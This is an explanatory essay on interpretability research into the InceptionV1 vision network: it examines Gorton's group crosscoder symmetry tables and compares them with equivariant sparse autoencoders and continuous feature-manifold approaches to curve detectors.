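The top left quarter compares rotations with rotations. It has a single diagonal because the curve matches itself only after a full turn. The bottom right quarter compares reflections with reflections and has the same pattern, since any two reflections differ by a rotation.

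The top right quarter compares rotations with reflections, and its stripe runs the other way. The rotation blocks go through the angles 0, 90, 180 and 270, while the reflection blocks go through 0, 270, 180 and 90. The block for r therefore matches sr³, and the block for r³ matches sr. The stripe wraps around the edge of the quarter, which leaves one match in the corner. The stripe's position depends on the feature's orientation, and for the curve at 90 degrees it is two places further along.

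A line looks the same after half a turn, so v₁₈₀ equals v₀ and v₂₇₀ equals v₉₀. Both halves of its vector become v₀, v₉₀, v₀, v₉₀, and every quarter of the table becomes a checkerboard:

| | e | r | r² | r³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **r** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **r²** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **r³** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With 16 rotations, half a turn is eight steps, so the checkerboard becomes a main diagonal with one extra stripe eight blocks above it and another eight blocks below. Four rotations are too few to show which way the stripes run in the top right quarter, but with 16 they clearly run perpendicular to the main diagonal.

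Gorton shows the tables of three features in order of decreasing curvature. The curve detectors match themselves only after a 360-degree rotation. The table for the line feature, f/295, has the two extra stripes expected of a pattern that repeats every 180 degrees. The stripes in real tables should be blurred, because curves at neighbouring angles excite some of the same neurons.

The same reasoning predicts tables for other shapes. In the ideal case, the number of full matches in any row equals the number of transformations that leave the pattern unchanged. Dividing 32 by this number gives the number of distinct versions of the pattern that the group can produce:

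| Pattern | Matches per row | Gap between stripes among the rotations | Rotations against reflections | Distinct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook or spiral | 1 | 16 blocks | no matches | 32 |
| Curve | 2 | 16 blocks | stripes | 16 |
| S-shape | 2 | 8 blocks | no matches | 16 |
| Line | 4 | 8 blocks | stripes | 8 |
| Square hatching | 8 | 4 blocks | stripes | 4 |
| Circle | 32 | none, every block matches | every block matches | 1 |

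The reflections are needed to separate some of these cases. An S-shape and a line both repeat after half a turn, so their rotation blocks give the same stripes, but only the line also matches its reflections.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so a strong block and a very weak one can still score 1. Checking the lengths of the blocks as well would make these tables more reliable.

The other check is to look at the images that activate the feature, because a feature that mixes two patterns can appear to have a symmetry that neither pattern has. Suppose a feature fires equally often for curves at 0 and 180 degrees. Its first block will be the average of v₀ and v₁₈₀, and half a turn swaps the two curves, which leaves the average unchanged. The table will then have the extra stripes of a line, although each curve repeats only after a full turn. Gorton's earlier SAE had a double-curve feature,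 so this is a realistic concern.

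## Judging the result: baselines, later tests and the case for continuous features

Gorton claims that the group crosscoder separates feature families more precisely than an ordinary SAE. The evidence is a pair of UMAP plots. Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and mapped its dictionary vectors with the same two runs of UMAP. The SAE's map had meaningful structure within families such as the curve detectors, but the borders between families were less obvious.

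The two maps use different measures of similarity, however. The crosscoder's map uses the highest score between two features over all 32 transformations, while the SAE's map uses the plain cosine. This difference alone could produce clearer clusters.

### How the measure can separate families by itself

Suppose two curve features a quarter turn apart excite different neurons, so their vectors have a cosine of 0. Suppose also that a curve and a line running in the same direction excite some of the same neurons, so their vectors have a cosine of 0.4.

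| Pair of features | Plain cosine | Highest score over the group |
|---|---|---|
| Curves at 0 and 90 degrees | 0 | 1 |
| Curve at 0 degrees and a line in the same direction | 0.4 | 0.4 |

By plain cosine, the curve is closer to the line than to the other curve, which blurs the border between the families. By the group measure, the curve is closer to the other curve, although the network's responses are the same in both columns. In this idealized case, the crosscoder's own vectors would also give the scores in the first column if Gorton compared them by plain cosine.

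A simple control would be to map the crosscoder's features again using plain cosine similarity instead of the group measure. If the clusters blurred, the group measure would be mostly responsible for their clarity. They might not blur, because the group measure can also raise the similarity between features from different families. For example, it would raise the similarity between the curve at 0 degrees and a line at right angles to it from 0 to 0.4.

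Gorton couldn't have applied the group measure directly to an SAE, because an SAE's dictionary vector has no blocks to reorder. The two plots show what a researcher gets from each method with little extra work, but they don't show that training a crosscoder finds cleaner features.

The method in Gorton's appendix would have been a fairer baseline, because it compares ordinary SAE features under the same group of transformations, but Gorton didn't publish its results.

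A UMAP plot is also weak evidence that one set of clusters is more distinct than another. It can show which features are neighbours, but the gaps between families on the plot are a poor guide to how different they are, because UMAP scales distances separately for each feature. Gorton does not report a more informative score calculated from the original similarities, such as the share of each feature's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its family in the 2020 classification.

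A causal test is missing too. For example, a researcher could take a photograph of a curve, replace the curve feature's contribution to mixed3b with its block for a quarter turn, and run the rest of the network. If the network uses the feature as the crosscoder describes it, activity in the next layer should shift toward the curve detectors for the new orientation. The weights give some reason to expect this. In a set of curve detectors that Olah and colleagues selected for their simplicity, earlier detectors excite later ones with the same orientation and inhibit those with the opposite orientation.

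### Support from a network with built-in rotation

The best support for the families themselves comes from the 2020 network in which half of the neurons had to have 16 rotated copies. Such a network follows the rule

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

where W is the weight between neurons a and b, and T replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. This guarantees that rotated copies exist, so the copies are not evidence of anything. But the rule doesn't determine which patterns the network learns to detect, so the counterparts of four known families in its version of mixed3b do count as evidence.

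Olah and colleagues called this a successful prediction. They had worried that researchers who interpret neurons by eye might be fooling themselves, and they considered it far from trivial to predict the features of a differently built network. The result makes it more likely that at least four of the families arise naturally from training on photographs. Divots are one of the clusters Gorton labelled. The evidence is still limited, because the researchers judged the resemblance by eye, the network classified images very poorly, and the experiment can't show whether the crosscoder puts the borders between families in the right places.

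### One dictionary for every orientation

*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025, revised 2026) proposed a different way to handle symmetry. The method learns a single dictionary for standard ("canonical") versions of images and a separate matrix that turns any activation vector into its rotated counterpart. Group crosscoders instead learn a block for every feature and transformation.

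The encoder reads the activations for any version of an image and should produce the same feature strengths each time. From these, the decoder rebuilds the activations for the canonical version. If g is a rotation and h is a reflection, two matrices M and R then supply the transformed activations:

$$a(g^p h^q I) \approx M^p R^q\, a(I)$$

Here a(I) is the activation vector for image I, and p and q are the number of times each transformation is applied. For example, a half turn is two quarter turns, so M is applied twice to a(I). Erdogan and Lucic train the matrices separately from the SAE, starting from the identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged.

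They first tested the idea on artificial data with known features. The activations had 16 dimensions and 8, 16, 18 or 32 underlying features, so the features in the two larger sets had to overlap. Each image had 4, 8, 16 or 32 transformed versions. The baselines were ordinary SAEs, a variant called archetypal SAEs, and group crosscoders.

Erdogan and Lucic measured how closely the learned directions matched the true ones and how well the learned features revealed which true features were active. Their equivariant SAEs beat the baselines on both measures, especially when there were many overlapping features, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the baselines learned directions that helped reconstruct many unrelated inputs but matched no true feature.

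Their own method was far from perfect. In a variant of the test with random canonical versions, they used the single best learned feature to detect each true one. The F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection, fell from between 0.61 and 0.68 with 8 true features to between 0.29 and 0.45 with 32.

The comparison is another sign that reconstruction error is a poor guide to feature quality. Gorton's paper does not report this error, but including it would not have settled whether the crosscoder's features were right.

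The comparison with group crosscoders is narrow. Erdogan and Lucic used their own implementation of the group crosscoder, and they built the artificial data on the same assumption as their method, that a single matrix transforms every feature. Their full results for classifiers trained on SAE outputs from images of simple shapes omit the group crosscoder. In those tests, equivariant SAEs usually beat ordinary ones. In one setting, the best equivariant SAE scored 0.73 at identifying a shape in a particular orientation, while the best ordinary SAE scored 0.37. None of the experiments tested whether a method could discover feature families, which is the purpose of Gorton's clustering.

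### How well a single matrix describes a rotation

Erdogan and Lucic also measured how well the matrices predict transformed activations in five trained networks. The table gives R², the share of the variance a prediction explains, only for quarter turns. "No change" means predicting that the activations stay the same.

| Network | No change | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 |
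| Fully connected autoencoder, simple shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 |
| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 0.908 | 0.942 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0.777 | 0.883 |

With reflections included, the learned matrices scored between 0.888 and 0.984.

The high scores are less impressive where the activations barely change. For the galaxy network, predicting no change leaves only 9.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the matrix accounts for about a third of that remainder. For the two autoencoders, the matrix accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance left unexplained by predicting no change. Erdogan and Lucic trained these small networks on rotated copies of simple shapes, so a matrix may predict InceptionV1's activations less well.

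If a matrix M worked well for mixed3b, it would give another fair baseline for Gorton's plots. A researcher could multiply an ordinary SAE's dictionary vectors by M to get rotated versions, then take the highest cosine similarity over all the transformations. If M worked well, a crosscoder's 32 blocks would also be largely predictable from its first block.

### Size and invariance

Erdogan and Lucic point out that a group crosscoder's dictionary grows in proportion to the size of the group. With the 3,840 features assumed earlier, a crosscoder for D32 has 59 million decoder weights. An equivariant SAE with the same number of features would need 1.8 million, plus about 460,000 for its two matrices, regardless of the group's size. It should also need fewer features, because one feature can cover every orientation.

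The crosscoder's extra weights let each feature change in its own way under each rotation, whereas M has to work for all features at once. Small errors in M could also build up over repeated multiplication. On trained networks, Erdogan and Lucic tested only quarter turns and flips, leaving larger groups to future work.

They also describe the group crosscoder as "invariant by construction" because its training uses only canonical inputs. This is true in the sense that one set of feature strengths predicts the activations for all 32 versions of an image. However, the encoder itself isn't invariant. If it is given the activations for a rotated photograph, a curve in that photograph will activate a different feature. Gorton's dictionary has families to find because it contains a separate feature for each orientation, whereas a fully invariant dictionary would have a single curve feature.

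Full invariance could be hard to achieve in mixed3b. Upright photographs contain curves at every angle, so a 0-degree curve rotated by 90 degrees looks like an ordinary 90-degree curve. An equivariant SAE would have to convert the rotated curve back to 0 degrees and leave the ordinary one unchanged, although their activation vectors may be almost identical. Gorton's approach avoids this problem by giving each orientation its own feature.

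### Many curve features or one

All of these methods treat a feature as a direction, but orientation is continuous. A family of curve detectors could therefore be many separate features or one feature that takes a continuous range of values. Such a feature traces a shape in activation space called a feature manifold, which for orientation is a closed loop.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested using continuity to decide whether to treat related features as one feature or several. If a network represents midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, it is more natural to treat the days as one multidimensional feature than as seven separate ones. Olah added that any such feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional features, so the choice depends partly on which description is more useful.

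An SAE cannot represent a loop as a single feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs tiled the circle, dividing it into arcs with one learned feature for each. Adding features kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens, although the data contained only one circle. The number of curve features in a dictionary may therefore depend on its size as well as on the network.

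Their other experiments give a reason for caution. When the signal varied in strength as well as position, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features at about two per dimension. A circle lies in two dimensions, so it would need only about four. The researchers also trained an SAE with 7,680 features on mixed3b and found many pairs of features pointing in almost the same direction. That could be a sign of tiling, but the pairs could also be plain duplicates. Both this SAE and Gorton's crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which the researchers note does little to prevent duplicates.

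Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that SAEs often mix tiling with a more compact solution, in which a few features together span the whole manifold. They argue that this helps explain why training runs produce different dictionaries, since there are many equally good ways to divide the same loop. A repeat of Gorton's experiment should therefore compare whole families between runs, because individual curve features could differ even if the family was stable.

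Bhalla and colleagues also grouped ordinary SAE features by how often they are active together. Features that tile one manifold tend not to be active together, because each covers a different part of it. On artificial data, the resulting groups matched the true manifolds. The method needs no rotated images, so it would be another useful baseline for finding families.

### One block for all curve orientations

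In June 2026, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, tested a model that can represent a manifold as a unit. Their block-sparse featurizer replaces each direction with a small group of directions:

$$x \approx \sum_{j \in S} z_j D_j$$

D_j is a block of directions, z_j is a list of coordinates within that block, and S is the small set of active blocks. The length of z_j gives the strength of the feature, and its direction can give a value such as orientation. (These blocks are unrelated to the transform blocks of a group crosscoder.)

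Fel and colleagues trained this model on InceptionV1 and showed the network artificial curves at every angle. The known neurons and SAE features each responded to a narrow range of angles, but a single block with 16 directions responded to all of them. The researchers concluded that the many curve features in SAEs are an artefact of the method rather than a property of the network.

Fel and colleagues then examined how the block's output changes as a curve turns through 360 degrees. Any repeating signal is a sum of waves, called harmonics, that complete one, two, three or more cycles during the turn. The first three harmonics accounted for 89 per cent of the variance. To check that the higher harmonics weren't noise, they kept only the first harmonic of the input and replaced the rest with random noise of equal strength. The higher harmonics almost disappeared from the output.

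The last row of the table below is a calculation added here for comparison. It assumes identical detectors for evenly spaced angles, each with a bell-shaped response whose standard deviation σ is 20 degrees. The share of harmonic ω is then proportional to exp(−σ²ω²), with σ in radians.

| Percentage of variance | 1 cycle | 2 cycles | 3 cycles | 4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's response to curves | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
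| Output of the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Output with noise in place of higher harmonics | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Identical bell-shaped detectors | 43.4 | 30.1 | 16.4 | 7.0 |

The simple detectors come close to the network's actual response. The harmonics are real, but a family of ordinary, fairly narrow curve detectors would also produce them, so they don't show whether the network has one curve feature or many.

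In their blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun interpret the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. They suggest that the second harmonic explains why some families of curve detectors repeat every 180 degrees. But the known families that repeat this way include line detectors, and a line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, which already explains why they repeat.

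The higher harmonics may help explain why SAEs find so many curve features. Each harmonic takes up two dimensions, so three take up six. At two features per dimension, that would allow about 12 curve features instead of four. This estimate is rough because Michaud and colleagues were unsure how their result applies to loops that ripple through extra dimensions.

Fel and colleagues' evidence for InceptionV1 is also descriptive. They changed the contents of blocks to control the output of an image generator, but they report no similar intervention on the curve block. They describe activations as sums of manifolds, but present this description as a model and expect other kinds of data to need other methods.

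### What this means for Gorton's clusters

If orientation is one continuous feature, the number of points in Gorton's curve cluster is not very informative about the network, because a larger dictionary could divide the same loop into more pieces. The cluster as a whole would be the more meaningful unit. Gorton's paper is compatible with this reading and mentions earlier evidence that the curve features form a manifold.

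The group measure already joins many of these pieces because it discounts differences in orientation. A UMAP plot can't show whether the remaining variation within a cluster, such as the range from corners to curves, is another dimension of a manifold or a series of separate features that happen to resemble one another.

The symmetry tables are more reliable because they don't depend on where one feature ends and the next begins. If the layer's response moves around a continuous loop as a pattern rotates, the 16 rotation blocks are 16 samples from that loop and should show the same symmetries.

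The tables could even provide a check on the harmonics. In the ideal case, after subtracting the average of the rotation blocks, the cosine similarity of two blocks that are k steps apart is

$$c_k = \sum_{\omega} s_\omega \cos(22.5^\circ\, \omega k)$$

where s_ω is the share of variance in harmonic ω. For a line, only the even harmonics are present, so the similarity after half a turn is 1. For a curve with the shares that Fel and colleagues measured in InceptionV1's response, it would be about −0.3. Gorton published the tables as images, but the underlying numbers would be enough to make this comparison without training another model.
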